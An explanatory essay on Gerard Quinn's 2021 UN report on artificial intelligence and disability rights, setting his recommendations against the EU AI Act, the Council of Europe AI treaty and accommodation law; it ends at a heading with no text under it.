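# Gerard Quinn's UN recommendations to governments on artificial intelligence and disability rights

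## The report and what it asks of governments

Gerard Quinn, an Irish law professor, wrote *Rights of persons with disabilities* (2021) as the United Nations Special Rapporteur on the rights of persons with disabilities. The report, numbered A/HRC/49/52, is addressed to the UN Human Rights Council and covers artificial intelligence (AI). Most of its twenty pages concern how governments and companies are handing decisions about jobs, benefits, insurance and schooling to software that may treat disabled people worse than others. Quinn closed with eight recommendations to states and separate lists for companies, national human rights institutions and UN bodies.

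### Quinn's mandate and his evidence

Quinn had worked on disability rights at the UN long before the Human Rights Council appointed him Special Rapporteur in October 2020. According to *Mr. Gerard Quinn* (2023), a profile by the human rights coalition Impact Iran, he was the lead contact for the world's national human rights institutions while states negotiated the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (below, the Convention). He also headed one organization's delegation in the UN working group of 2004. Heba Hagrass, an Egyptian parliamentarian, later succeeded him as Special Rapporteur.

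A Special Rapporteur is an independent expert who advises states on the Council's behalf. Northeastern University School of Law's *Special Rapporteur on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* explains that the Council created the disability post in 2014, with a three-year term, and that its holder visits countries, reviews complaints and reports every year to the Council and the UN General Assembly. *The Special Procedures of the Human Rights Council*, a guide from the international human rights federation FIDH, also lists letters to governments, urgent appeals and press releases. A Special Rapporteur cannot compel anyone to act, whether by fining a company or striking down a law. Governments are not legally required to follow the recommendations, though a government that ignores them may still be breaking the treaty on which they are based.

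Quinn sent a questionnaire to states, human rights institutions, UN agencies, civil society groups, businesses and disabled people, and received 35 contributions. The pandemic kept him from visiting any country in 2020 or 2021. This is little evidence for claims about the whole world, and much of the report relies on published research and the work of other UN experts. The contributions did supply some useful details. For example, journalists had reported that an algorithm at Austria's public employment agency gave disabled job seekers a negative weighting, so they got less help finding work. Austria's Ombudsman told Quinn that the tool was out of use pending a ruling by the Supreme Administrative Court.

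The report is dated 28 December 2021. Quinn presented it to the Council on 14 March 2022, the date of Australia's reply in the Australian foreign ministry's *Interactive Dialogue with the Special Rapporteur* (2022). Speakers generally welcomed it, according to UN Geneva's press summary, *Human Rights Council Discusses Artificial Intelligence*. One speaker regretted that the theme was so remote from the millions of people who lack food and water, let alone digital technology. This objection about priorities has some force, but less than it seems, because Quinn had discussed biometric identity schemes, in which a machine's reading of someone's body can determine whether they get health care, schooling or a vote. The World Bank had already consulted disabled people about such schemes in West Africa.

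### The treaty duty behind the advice

The 2006 Convention places legal duties on the states that join it. Quinn bases his case on article 4(1)(e), which he quotes in paragraph 37. It requires states to eliminate disability discrimination "by any person, organization or private enterprise". A government must therefore act when an employer or a bank discriminates through an AI system, and acting on a private company means regulating it. The duty also applies to the EU, which describes itself and its member states as parties to the Convention in *HRC62*, a statement to the Council by its diplomatic service, the EEAS.

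Quinn writes that article 4(1)(e) "certainly engages" governments' responsibility to regulate, whereas a separate duty to promote good technology design at an early stage only "hints" at that responsibility. Article 4(1)(e) requires a result but lets governments choose how to achieve it, so a government could reply that its discrimination law already covers an employer who uses software to turn people away. Quinn's answer has to come from his account of how AI works. A law that relies on victims to complain will fail if they cannot find out what happened to them. That is a good argument for duties that apply before anyone is harmed, but it is an inference, and Quinn himself asked the UN committee that oversees the Convention to consider clarifying what states must do.

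The same article explains the report's emphasis on equal treatment. People usually associate technology and disability with accessibility, meaning design that disabled people in general can use, provided before any individual asks. Quinn acknowledges accessibility in paragraph 38 of the report, then names equal treatment as his core concern. Accessible technology can still treat people unequally. For example, a job test may work perfectly with a blind applicant's screen reader and still score that applicant unfairly.

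### Four causes of harm

In paragraph 73(b), Quinn traces the harm to four causes: unrepresentative data, a lack of transparency, the bypassing of reasonable accommodation and a lack of effective remedies. He uses a hiring system as his main example of how they build on one another.

Suppose an employer wants software to pick out the best applicants. The developer needs examples of good employees, and usually uses past hires whom the employer judged successful. The system learns a pattern of the "standard" good employee from their records, which may include education, work history, age and even video of interviews. It then ranks new applicants by how well they match that pattern. If the employer seldom hired disabled people, the pattern will reflect few of their careers, and an applicant with an unusual work history or manner on camera will match it badly, even if nobody intended this. Quinn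 allows for an exception where a company already hired inclusively, but says one cannot yet count on that.

Quinn only partly accepts the argument, which developers tend to make, that better data will remove the bias. Disability is far more varied than a characteristic such as age, so a fully representative data set is hard to build, though in his view not impossible. He also cites researchers' finding that some lending models linked correct capitalization in loan applications with creditworthiness. An applicant whose disability affects their typing could lose points for something that has no bearing on whether they will repay. More data may not fix this, since a correlation that holds for most borrowers can still be wrong about that applicant.

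Discrimination by AI systems is hard to detect because companies keep the workings of their systems secret as intellectual property, few people can read the code, and even those who can may not understand a system that has learned its own rules. Quinn adds that organizations sometimes delete data about disability, or never collect it, to protect privacy. Without that data, no one can check whether the system discriminated.

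The third cause is specific to disability. Reasonable accommodation is a change that an employer or other body makes so that a particular disabled person can exercise a right on an equal basis with others, provided the change does not impose a disproportionate burden. A recruiter who meets an applicant can ask whether different equipment or hours would let them do the job. If software rejects the applicant first, the recruiter never gets to ask. Timed online tests cause a similar problem, because someone who uses assistive technology may need longer and the system records the extra minutes as lack of skill.

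The rejected applicant is then unlikely to complain, because they don't know that anything went wrong. Quinn found only a handful of formal complaints, investigations or lawsuits over AI and disability discrimination anywhere. Few complaints could also mean little harm, and he gives no figures for how often hiring systems wrongly reject disabled people. He relies on documented examples and an explanation of how the harm occurs. In a later speech, *Statement by Mr. Gerard Quinn* (2023), he told the Convention's member states more directly that people who do not know they have lost out cannot challenge it. If so, a complaints procedure will achieve little unless someone also has to disclose that AI was used in the decision.

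### The eight recommendations to states

Paragraph 76 opens with the words "States are encouraged to", and they govern everything that follows. Within that limit the verbs differ a good deal in strength. "Ensure", "insist" and "adhere" call for a result. "Broaden", "explore" and "support" call for an effort. "Consider" calls only for a decision, and the decision may be no. In shortened form, Quinn encourages states to:

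- (a) *broaden, inform and deepen* the national debate on AI with the Convention explicitly in mind (effort);
- (b) *ensure* that AI regulations include human rights standards and an explicit prohibition of uses or effects that discriminate against disabled people or harm them (result);
- (c) *consider* a moratorium on the sale and use of the systems most likely to discriminate, perhaps including facial and emotion recognition, until adequate safeguards exist (decision only);
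- (d) *ensure* that laws on human rights due diligence include disability and cover the purchase, development, deployment and operation of AI (result);
- (e) *insist* on reasonable accommodation wherever AI systems operate (result), and *explore* the use of AI to flag when someone needs it (effort);
- (f) *adhere* to disability-inclusive procurement standards, and buy AI only if it complies with human rights (result);
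- (g) *support* disabled people's organizations in building the capacity to monitor AI's effects (effort);
- (h) *consider* reporting on progress to UN treaty bodies and in other international reviews (decision only).

Recommendation (c), on a moratorium, contains the most drastic measure but uses one of the weakest verbs. A government can comply by studying a moratorium, rejecting it and explaining why. It can meet recommendation (b) only by having an explicit prohibition.

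Some of the strong verbs also come with conditions. Under (d), Quinn wants states to make due diligence legislation comprehensive, and those considering such a law to include disability in it. He does not plainly tell a government with no law and no plans that it must adopt one. The duty to consult disabled people is worded more firmly than anything in the list. Two paragraphs earlier, in his conclusions, he writes that the Convention requires governments to involve disabled people and their organizations when AI systems are developed, bought and used.

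### What Quinn asks of companies

Quinn recommends three of the best-known tools of AI regulation, impact assessments, transparency and redress, to businesses but leaves them off his list for states. In paragraph 78, he says businesses "should" publish accessible information about how their systems work and offer remedies outside the courts. They should also carry out an impact assessment of every new AI tool, a study of how it may affect people's rights, in close consultation with disabled people's organizations. Quinn also asks them for more representative data and for human rights due diligence, a company's continuing process of finding, preventing and accounting for its effects on human rights.

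The report's recommendations on the four causes of harm seem unevenly divided between states and companies. Its specific recommendations on poor data, secrecy and missing remedies are all for companies. Only the bypassing of accommodation has a recommendation to states that directly addresses it.

These business duties become government tasks by two routes. First, article 4(1)(e) of the Convention requires states to eliminate discrimination by private companies, which will be hard while assessment and disclosure remain voluntary. Second, a due diligence law under recommendation (d) would turn good practice into an obligation. Impact assessments fit easily into such a law because, as Quinn notes, companies are already expected to make them and consult the people affected under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Redress fits less well. The remedies in paragraph 78 add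 to whatever the courts provide, and no recommendation in paragraph 76 concerns the courts, so redress depends almost entirely on the Convention. When a government uses AI itself, for instance to decide who gets a benefit, the Convention binds it directly and neither route is needed.

Summaries often omit these distinctions. UN Geneva reports that Quinn "called for maximum transparency" in the design and use of AI, but does not say who should provide it. The European Disability Forum, an umbrella body of disabled people's organizations, lists states, business, human rights institutions and civil society together as those who must deal with AI's harms, following Quinn's own conclusions. The difference matters when judging a government, because it cannot publish a private vendor's documentation on the vendor's behalf but can require the vendor to publish it. One can then ask whom the rule covers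 and what happens to a company that ignores it.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act was still a proposal when Quinn wrote. It became law in 2024 and is now the main measure against which his recommendations can be tested. The European Commission describes four levels of risk. The EU bans nine practices outright, including emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. It permits high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, under strict requirements that include risk assessment, good-quality data, record-keeping and human oversight. Chatbots and AI-generated content are subject to disclosure rules, and the great majority of systems, such as spam filters, face no new rules. Most high-risk duties fall on the provider, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, such as a firm that sells hiring software. The deployer, which uses the system in its own work, such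 as an employer that buys that software, has duties of oversight and monitoring. The high-risk duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or education, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The law firm Cooley counts these as delays of sixteen and twelve months. The stated reason was that technical standards and national supervisory authorities were not ready.

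Under the amended article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. The European Union made clear that a provider may keep selling copies of the same model. A hiring program like the one in Quinn's example, which learned from an employer's past hires, could therefore go on sale in 2026 and remain in use after December 2027 without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. That date appears in the article on existing systems, so a benefits-scoring tool that first reaches the market in 2028 should have to comply from the start, although Cooley lists the date as though it covered every system for public authorities.

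## Deciding which systems to ban, pause or assess

A government concerned about an AI system can ban it, suspend it until someone shows it is safe, or allow it on condition that someone studies its effects. Quinn recommended all three. It makes sense to consider them in that order because a banned system doesn't need to be assessed.

### Prohibiting discrimination

In recommendation (b), Quinn calls for an explicit ban on "discriminatory and harmful uses or impacts" of AI. The word "impacts" is important because a ban on deliberate discrimination would cover an employer who sets software to reject people with a history of illness, but would miss most of Quinn's examples, in which nobody intended any harm. His research found no national law aimed specifically at AI discrimination against disabled people, so governments had few models to follow.

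Legislators can write a ban as a general rule about effects or as a list of forbidden practices. A general rule covers systems that nobody has thought of yet. But disability varies so much that almost any test puts someone at a disadvantage, so the rule would need a defence for an employer who tests something the job really requires and has offered reasonable accommodation. If the defence is too generous, employers will escape liability by showing that the software works well on average. A list is easier to obey and enforce, though it misses whatever is not on it. Under either kind of law, a rejected applicant should be able to win a claim by showing what the software did, without proving what the employer intended.

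Article 5 of the AI Act is a list. Only one of its prohibitions mentions disability: article 5(1)(b), on systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* break it into four conditions:

- someone sells, supplies or uses the system;
- the system exploits a vulnerability due to disability, age or a specific social or economic situation;
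- the exploitation has the aim or the effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour;
- the distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

All four conditions must be met, with a plausible causal link between the exploitation and the harm. The distortion need not be intentional. One of the Commission's examples is a mental health chatbot that exploits a user's disability to sell them expensive medical products. The Commission also accepts that harm that would be minor for most people may be significant for a disabled person.

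In the Commission's view, a system that disabled people cannot use does not exploit their vulnerabilities, because it does not target those vulnerabilities. Article 5 therefore does not protect a blind applicant who cannot get past the first page of an online job test.

A hiring program that wrongly rejects the same applicant will usually fail the test too, because it does not meet the third condition: it changes the employer's decision, not the applicant's behaviour. Article 5(1)(b) protects disabled people from manipulation, which is a real danger, but it does little to prevent the discrimination that Quinn wrote about. The guidelines support this reading in a passage on poverty, where the Commission writes that a system with an accidental bias from its training data does not automatically exploit anyone. The guidelines do not bind the courts, according to the European Commission's *Commission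 publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). However, the condition about distorted behaviour is in the Act itself, so a court would have little room to ignore it.

In July 2026 the European Union extended its list of banned AI systems to include those that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, but it did not change the disability provision.

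### Pausing facial and emotion recognition

Quinn names facial and emotion recognition as candidates for a moratorium because they may misread disabled people. Facial analysis may work badly for people with Down's syndrome, achondroplasia (a form of dwarfism), a cleft lip or albinism, for blind people whose eyes look unusual, and for anyone who turns away from the camera. Emotion recognition may misclassify the expressions of autistic people, people with Parkinson's disease and people who have had a stroke. Quinn also cites evidence that some algorithms rated disabled people as untrustworthy because their faces did not fit a programmed standard. Such an error could make someone look like a threat at a security checkpoint.

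Quinn gives no error rates, and most of these claims are about what "may" happen. He takes many of the conditions from a 2019 research roadmap by Anhong Guo and colleagues. The list is more useful for deciding which failures to test for than for estimating how common they are.

Emotion recognition can also do harm when it is accurate. Quinn refers to a report that using it on students can reveal learning disabilities, which they may have had good reason to keep private. Better accuracy would reduce the first problem but make this one worse, so an audit that measured only accuracy could approve a system that ought to fail.

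Evidence of this kind supports a pause better than a permanent ban. Besides a moratorium, Quinn suggests postponing any deployment until disabled people's organizations have taken part in a full audit of the effects. Postponement alone might leave existing systems running, so a government has to say whether it wants them switched off. It must also define which systems the pause covers, because a rule against software that analyzes faces could cover the eye-tracking tools that Quinn praises for helping disabled people communicate.

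The test for ending the pause matters most. If nobody has said who runs the audit and what result would pass, the moratorium will probably last until ministers lose interest. The audit needs to report results for small groups separately. If a system misreads every member of a group that makes up one in a thousand of the population, its overall accuracy falls by at most a tenth of a percentage point, which nobody would notice.

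The EU chose permanent bans on a few uses instead of a pause. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended AI Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the current wording. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) has banned systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety purposes. The exception could cause trouble because a school might argue that software used to look for signs of a learning disability serves a medical purpose, although that is close to the use that worried Quinn.

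Emotion recognition remains lawful outside work and education. The July 2026 amendment lists it among the high-risk biometric systems, so police and border guards may use it under the Act's strict duties, provided another law permits them to. Noori (2025), in a guide to the Act for the European Disability Forum, compares the Act to a product safety law because it limits how the police may use a technology but does not authorize them to use it.

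The rules are stricter for real-time facial recognition in public places, which police may use only to find certain victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in serious crimes. They also need an impact assessment and approval from a judge or independent authority, though in an emergency they may start before approval if they request it within 24 hours. Article 5 also forbids systems that sort people by their biometric data to infer their race, religion, political opinions, trade union membership or sexual orientation. Disability is not on that list, so this ban does not cover software that guesses from a face whether someone is disabled.

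EU governments can still adopt part of Quinn's moratorium. Police may use real-time biometric identification only where national law authorizes it, so a government can prevent its use by not passing such a law. A government can also tell its police and border guards not to buy emotion recognition systems. Stopping private firms from selling these systems would be harder, because the EU's AI Act sets common rules for the whole EU market.

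### Assessing the rest

For systems that stay in use, Quinn relies on human rights due diligence and impact assessments. Under recommendation (d), companies would have to carry out due diligence on their AI systems and before they share or use large collections of data about individuals. A government that writes such a law has to decide which companies it covers. A threshold based on employee numbers seems a poor fit for AI, because a firm with thirty staff can sell hiring software to thousands of employers.

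Within due diligence, an impact assessment looks at one system. ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, wants such assessments to involve the people affected throughout, to continue over a system's whole life and to provide for an effective remedy. Together with Quinn's advice, that suggests a method along these lines:

1. Describe the decision, what the system contributes to it and how staff made it before.
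2. Identify the people it affects, including people with different kinds of disability.
3. Work out with them and their organizations how the system could treat each group worse, and test whether it does.
4. Fix the system, offer a way around it or abandon it.
5. Record who is responsible for the remaining risks and how people can complain.
6. Repeat the work when the system, its data or its use changes.

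Companies will be tempted to skip the fourth step. An assessment made after the contract is signed, by people who cannot cancel it, will mostly just produce a document. One can judge an assessment by whether it changed anything, or at least could have.

Quinn wants companies to assess every new AI tool for its effects on disabled people's rights, in consultation with disabled people's organizations. This seems too broad. These organizations have limited staff, and if companies must consult them about every spam filter, they will have less time for the systems used to decide who gets a job or a benefit.

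The EU went much further in the other direction. Article 27 of the AI Act requires a "fundamental rights impact assessment" from only some deployers of high-risk systems:

- public bodies;
- private organizations that provide public services;
- organizations that use AI for credit scoring or for certain insurance decisions.

The European Commission's *Recital 96* gives education, health care, social services and housing as examples of public services. A bank whose lending model marked down applicants for poor capitalization, as in one of Quinn's examples, would have to make an assessment, but most private employers would not.

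Article 27 requires the deployer to describe how, when and how often it will use the system. The deployer must also identify the people likely to be affected, the specific risks to them and the arrangements for human oversight. Finally, it must set out what it will do if those risks materialize, including how it will handle complaints. It can meet this last requirement with a plan for dealing with harm after it happens, whereas Quinn wants assessments to identify and correct the harm. Article 27 also does not mention disability, so an agency could list "applicants" as the affected group and never ask whether disabled applicants fare worse.

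Article 27 does not require deployers to consult anyone. Recital 96 says they "could involve" representatives of affected groups where appropriate, but a recital explains a law and does not create a duty by itself. The deployer must make the assessment before first use, send the results to the market surveillance authority (the national body that supervises AI products), and update the assessment when it considers that something has changed. In similar cases it may rely on an earlier assessment or on one from the provider. Reuse saves money, but a provider's assessment of its product in one country may miss how a particular agency treats disabled people in another.

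The Article 27 duty now applies from 2 December 2027, though older guides, such as the Spanish consumer federation CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), give August 2026 as the starting date. The Commission's AI Office has to write a template questionnaire for deployers to fill in. In July 2026 the European Union reworded that instruction but kept the words "shall develop", which suggests that no official version existed by then. The new wording also lets deployers reuse parts of a data protection assessment that already cover the same points. Governments that want to start earlier can use other models. Mantelero's *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024), for example, sets out the main elements of a template.

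When Quinn wrote, the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, was only considering an AI treaty, which it opened for signature in September 2024. Article 16 requires states to have measures to identify, prevent and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights. These measures must take account, where appropriate, of the views of people whose rights may be affected, though "where appropriate" gives a reluctant government wide discretion over whether to consult them. Much like Quinn's recommendation (c), Article 16 also requires each state to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on certain uses, but it lets the state decide. The treaty takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, and binds only the states that ratify it. It covers public authorities directly but gives governments more choice over how to deal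 with private companies.

### Three cases

Quinn describes video interview tools that score applicants on how enthusiastic they look and sound, and would have governments consider suspending them. The AI Act appears to ban this use outright. Article 5(1)(f) refers to the workplace and does not name recruitment, but it would be odd to let employers read applicants' emotions and forbid them to read employees'. The provider might then replace "enthusiasm" with "attention span" or "extroversion", which Quinn says these tools also measure. Neither is obviously an emotion, so the new version could be lawful as a high-risk hiring system. It could still give a low score to an applicant whose face moves less because of Parkinson's disease. Quinn's ban on discriminatory impacts would cover both versions, because it does not depend on what the provider calls the score.

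The two approaches treat a private employer's résumé filter quite differently. Quinn would forbid its discriminatory effects and expect an impact assessment made with disabled people's organizations. Under the Act, the filter is a high-risk system, so once the duties apply, the provider must meet the data and testing requirements. The employer must assign someone competent to oversee the filter and suspend its use if it appears to endanger people's rights. A supermarket chain does not have to make an article 27 assessment, but a private hospital using the same filter probably does, because it provides a public service, even though a rejected applicant suffers the same harm in both cases.

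An EU government could close this gap by passing a law that requires every employer to assess its hiring software. The Act allows EU countries to pass laws that protect workers better when employers use AI. It is less clear whether job applicants count as "workers" for this purpose, so a careful legislator would name them in the law.

The third case is a public agency that uses AI to decide who is eligible for a benefit. The two approaches are closest here. Quinn worries about such systems because so many disabled people live in poverty and a wrong refusal can leave them without an income. As a public body, the agency must make an article 27 assessment and submit the results. It also cannot use a system that is missing from the EU's register. If the system was already in use before December 2027, though, the agency may have until August 2030 to comply. The EU rules still do not require consultation,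 which Quinn regards as a duty under the Convention. Without waiting for the EU, the government can instruct its own agencies to consult.

### Risk or rights

All three results follow from the Act's levels of risk, which make a person's protection depend on how a system is classified. Noori lists the choice to build the law on risks instead of rights as one of its shortcomings. An applicant has a right not to face discrimination whatever the software's category. Under the Act, a provider that decides its system is not high-risk after all must document its reasons and register the system, but avoids the main duties. The boundary of the high-risk category is still being settled, and Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission has issued new draft guidelines on it.

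Critics also object that the Act treats disability as a weakness. The Commission's guidelines define disability much as the Convention does, as the result of impairments interacting with barriers in society, but they describe article 5(1)(b) as protection against the exploitation of disabled people's "limitations and weaknesses". In the chatbot example, they describe people who seek mental health support as having "limited intellectual capacities", which confuses mental health conditions with intellectual disability. This wording suits a rule about manipulation but is a poor basis for dealing with discrimination, where the fault lies in the software and the applicant may be perfectly able to do the job.

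Defenders of the Act can reply that it was never meant to do this alone. It leaves EU data protection law in force, and Noori points to complaints under equality or data protection law as another route where the Act does not apply. Equality law is also the natural place for a ban on discriminatory effects, since it protects people regardless of the technology involved. This is a good answer to the charge that the Act leaves disabled people without rights, but a less convincing one to Quinn, who thought that victims seldom knew enough to complain. Product rules can lead to a fault being found before anyone complains, but the AI Act does not require most private employers to carry out the assessment that would look for it.

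## Providing accommodation and buying accessible systems

Impact assessments are mostly used to find patterns across groups. Some barriers stop only one or two applicants, and the way to deal with those is to change the process for these people. In recommendation (e), Quinn tells governments to insist on such changes wherever AI systems operate. In recommendation (f), he asks them to buy systems that allow these changes.

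### What the duty covers

Article 2 of the Convention limits reasonable accommodation to changes that are "necessary and appropriate" in a particular case and do not impose a "disproportionate or undue burden". Refusing such a change is a form of discrimination.

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which oversees the treaty, explains the duty at length in *General comment no. 6 (2018) on equality and non-discrimination*. The Committee says "reasonable" means only that the change works for the person who needs it. Cost matters at the next step, when an employer can argue that the burden is too great. The employer has to prove this, and the Committee looks at the assets of the whole organization. A supermarket chain could not refuse an applicant extra time on a test because its recruitment team had spent its budget.

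Accessibility is a separate duty:

| | Accessibility | Reasonable accommodation |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it serves | Disabled people in general | One disabled person |
| When it applies | Before anyone asks | When that person needs it |
| Whether cost is an excuse | No, though states may introduce it gradually | Yes, if the burden is disproportionate |
| Example in an online test | Every question works with a screen reader | One applicant gets a break halfway through because of a health condition |

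The Committee had already made this distinction between groups and individuals in *General Comment No. 2*, on accessibility. The two duties also complement each other, since an employer that is still making its test accessible can accommodate a particular applicant in the meantime.

### Planning before anyone applies

Quinn writes in paragraph 42 that the accommodation duty "may have an anticipatory dimension". He means that employers should consider in advance what changes disabled people might need. His example is AI screening and interview tools, because they will predictably cause trouble for some applicants.

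Quinn's version of the duty to accommodate applies before there are any applicants. This is hard to reconcile with general comment No. 6, where the Committee calls accommodation an "individualized reactive duty" and puts advance work under accessibility. The same paragraph extends the duty to cases where nobody has made a request, if the employer should have realized that a person had a disability and might need a change, but this still concerns an actual applicant.

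The readings require different things of an employer that uses a timed online test. If the duty began only with a request, the employer would need a contact address and someone with the power to change the test. Under the Committee's fuller reading, the employer must also notice problems. If an applicant writes in a comments box that her screen reader cannot open the fourth question, the employer should respond even though she has not asked for anything. A fully automated process will fail her because nobody reads the comment. Under Quinn's reading, the employer should have thought about screen readers before launching the test and have an alternative ready.

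Quinn's claim is modest, since he says "may" and speaks of "considering" accommodation. Read as a duty to plan, it is compatible with the Committee's account. Legislators should still be careful about which duty covers what, because employers can argue that an adjustable time limit costs too much if it counts as accommodation, but not if it counts as accessibility. It seems better to have accessibility rules cover features that many people need and keep accommodation for needs that no designer could foresee. Planning also removes an excuse for employers, who might otherwise buy a test with a fixed timer and later say that changing it is too expensive, when choosing a different test at the start might have cost nothing.

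### Why bias testing cannot replace accommodation

A hypothetical employer receives applications from 1,000 non-disabled people and 100 disabled people. It selects 200 of the non-disabled applicants (20%) and 19 of the disabled applicants (19%). The selection rate for disabled applicants is therefore 0.95 times the rate for non-disabled applicants. Under the usual American rule of thumb for race and sex discrimination, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, so an auditor who applied that rule to disability would pass this system.

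Five of the 100 disabled applicants use screen readers. All five fail the test because listening to the questions takes longer than reading them, and they run out of time. Of the other 95, 19 pass, which is 20%, the same rate as for everyone else. At that rate, one of the five would have passed. The barrier therefore lowers the pass rate for disabled applicants only from 20% to 19%, although it excludes every screen-reader user.

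Reporting the results of screen-reader users separately is of limited help when there are few of them. Even if the test were fair to them, each would have an 80% chance of rejection, and all five would fail about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so the auditor cannot tell whether they faced a barrier or were unlucky. At least fourteen would have to take the test, and all of them fail, for the probability of that result under a fair test to be below 5%. Few employers will see fourteen screen-reader users in one round of hiring. A large supplier could combine results from many employers, but only if applicants were willing to say what equipment they use.

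Watching one screen-reader user take the test would probably reveal the problem in an afternoon, and giving the five applicants enough time would fix it without any statistics. Bias testing is still necessary for other problems, because people don't know to ask for accommodation when they don't know that a résumé filter has marked them down.

### Making accommodation work

Before a test starts, an employer has to tell applicants what it involves and how to request a change. In paragraph 46, Quinn suggests offering alternative tests that do not restrict disabled applicants' opportunity to use their skills. The alternative should measure what the job needs. If speed matters, as it may in data entry, the employer should measure how fast the applicant works with the equipment they would have in the job.

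Quinn also says that accommodation during testing should get "equal weight", which presumably means that a result from an adjusted test counts as much as any other. If the software ranks people by score, an applicant who had an interview instead has no score and may drop off the list. Extra time achieves little if the software scores the extra minutes as a lack of skill. Someone needs to follow a few adjusted applications through to the final decision to check for such problems.

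Quinn's most unusual suggestion is a parallel hiring route without algorithms for a certain percentage of all candidates. Because non-disabled people would use it too, being on that route would not mark someone as disabled. Quinn gives no percentage, but if an employer sends a random 5% of applicants to a human recruiter and another 1% ask for one, about five in six people on the human route will have made no request. The employer can also compare the recruiter's choices with the software's. A random draw alone would leave out people who need the route, so the employer must also admit anyone who needs it as an accommodation. The main drawback is the cost of recruiters' time, which most employers bought the software to save.

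In recommendation (e), Quinn also asks governments to explore AI that flags when someone needs accommodation, subject to the person's right to privacy. A system could do this by guessing from typing speed or facial movements that an applicant is disabled and telling the employer. That would reveal something the applicant may have chosen to keep private, and the guess might be wrong. A safer design would offer every applicant the same list of adjustments and let them choose. If the software detects that someone is struggling, it can show them the offer without telling anyone else. The employer should ask what adjustment the applicant needs, without asking for a diagnosis, and keep the answer from whoever makes the hiring decision.

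Quinn wants governments to work with disabled people and AI experts to educate developers, employers and public bodies about all this. The EU could do so through article 4 of the AI Act, on "AI literacy", though the July 2026 amendment weakened that article. Companies previously had to do their best to ensure that staff had sufficient knowledge. In the amended text, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, they must "take measures to support" the development of that knowledge. The European Commission must also publish practical examples of how to comply, and it could include one about an applicant who asks for more time.

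A government could judge whether the duty works by collecting figures on how many applicants ask for changes, how long they wait and how many then get the job. If a large employer reports no requests, it has probably made the request form hard to find.

### EU law

The AI Act does not require providers or deployers to make reasonable accommodation, but EU employment law requires employers to do so. According to guidelines from the Publications Office of the European Union, employers have had this duty under the Employment Equality Directive (Directive 2000/78) since long before the Act. The duty covers recruitment and applies whatever the software's risk category. A simple timed test with a fixed pass mark may not count as AI under the Act, but the employer must still accommodate disabled people who take it.

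This division of labour makes some sense, because the employer deals with the applicant and the software's provider usually does not, but it leaves two gaps. First, the directive covers only work, so someone who needs a change to an automated benefits or banking process has to rely on national law. Second, an employer may have to provide an accommodation that its software does not support, because the AI Act does not expressly require providers to make a test's timer adjustable or to let a recruiter override a score for this purpose.

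The Act does more for accessibility. In *Ensure accessibility requirements for all AI* (2022), the European Disability Forum complained that the draft contained no mandatory accessibility requirements and left accessibility to voluntary codes of conduct for systems outside the high-risk category. The Forum wanted a duty for all AI, but article 16(l) of the final Act requires only providers of high-risk systems to comply with the accessibility requirements of two earlier directives. The Act's recital on the subject adds that they should do so "by design", so a provider should not plan to add accessibility after a complaint.

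The reach of article 16(l) is less clear. According to the Council of the European Union, one of the directives covers public sector websites and apps, and the other sets minimum requirements for certain key products and services. Hiring software for a private employer does not obviously fall under either, so article 16(l) would add little for such software if it only repeated existing duties. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act* takes the broader view that the article is "not simply a cross-reference" and requires providers of high-risk systems to ensure compliance. That reading gives the article a purpose, and the Commission could usefully confirm it before the duty starts to apply in December 2027.

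Article 10, on data, would probably not address the timed test in the example. It requires providers of high-risk systems to use sufficiently representative data, examine them for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures against any they find. But the time limit is part of the test's design, and better data would not change it. Article 9 is more promising because it requires providers to identify foreseeable risks to fundamental rights and reduce them through design where technically feasible. Providers must also consider effects on "vulnerable groups" as appropriate. A conscientious provider would then think of screen-reader users, though the article does not mention them.

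EU data protection law restricts the use of the health data that a company needs to look for bias against disabled people. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems use it for this purpose in exceptional cases. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended this permission to deployers and other AI systems, because bias can also come from the way an organization uses a system. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

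The new article 4a allows this only when synthetic, anonymous or other data would not be enough. The company must protect the data, keep them from other parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The ban on sharing could make outside audits difficult, depending on whether an auditor working for the employer counts as another party. The article covers only the detection and correction of bias, so an employer cannot rely on it to identify people who may need accommodation. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) stresses that the amendment creates no obligation to test. Providers of high-risk systems will have to look for bias under article 10, but an employer may choose not to check its own results.

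### The American guidance

In May 2022, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, addressed these problems more directly in advice on how the Americans with Disabilities Act applies to hiring software. It said employers might have to offer an applicant another format or more time, and could be liable for a vendor's test that screened out someone able to do the job with accommodation. It also warned employers about vendors who called their products "bias-free". Such claims usually rest on comparisons between groups, but each disability is different, so a product can pass those comparisons and still exclude a particular person.

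The EEOC removed the document from its website in January 2025, after the change of president. The advice never had the force of law, and the Act still requires employers to accommodate applicants, but employers lost a plain official explanation of what that duty means for software. For other governments, the document remains a good model for applying an existing accommodation duty to AI without passing a new law.

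### Buying systems that allow accommodation

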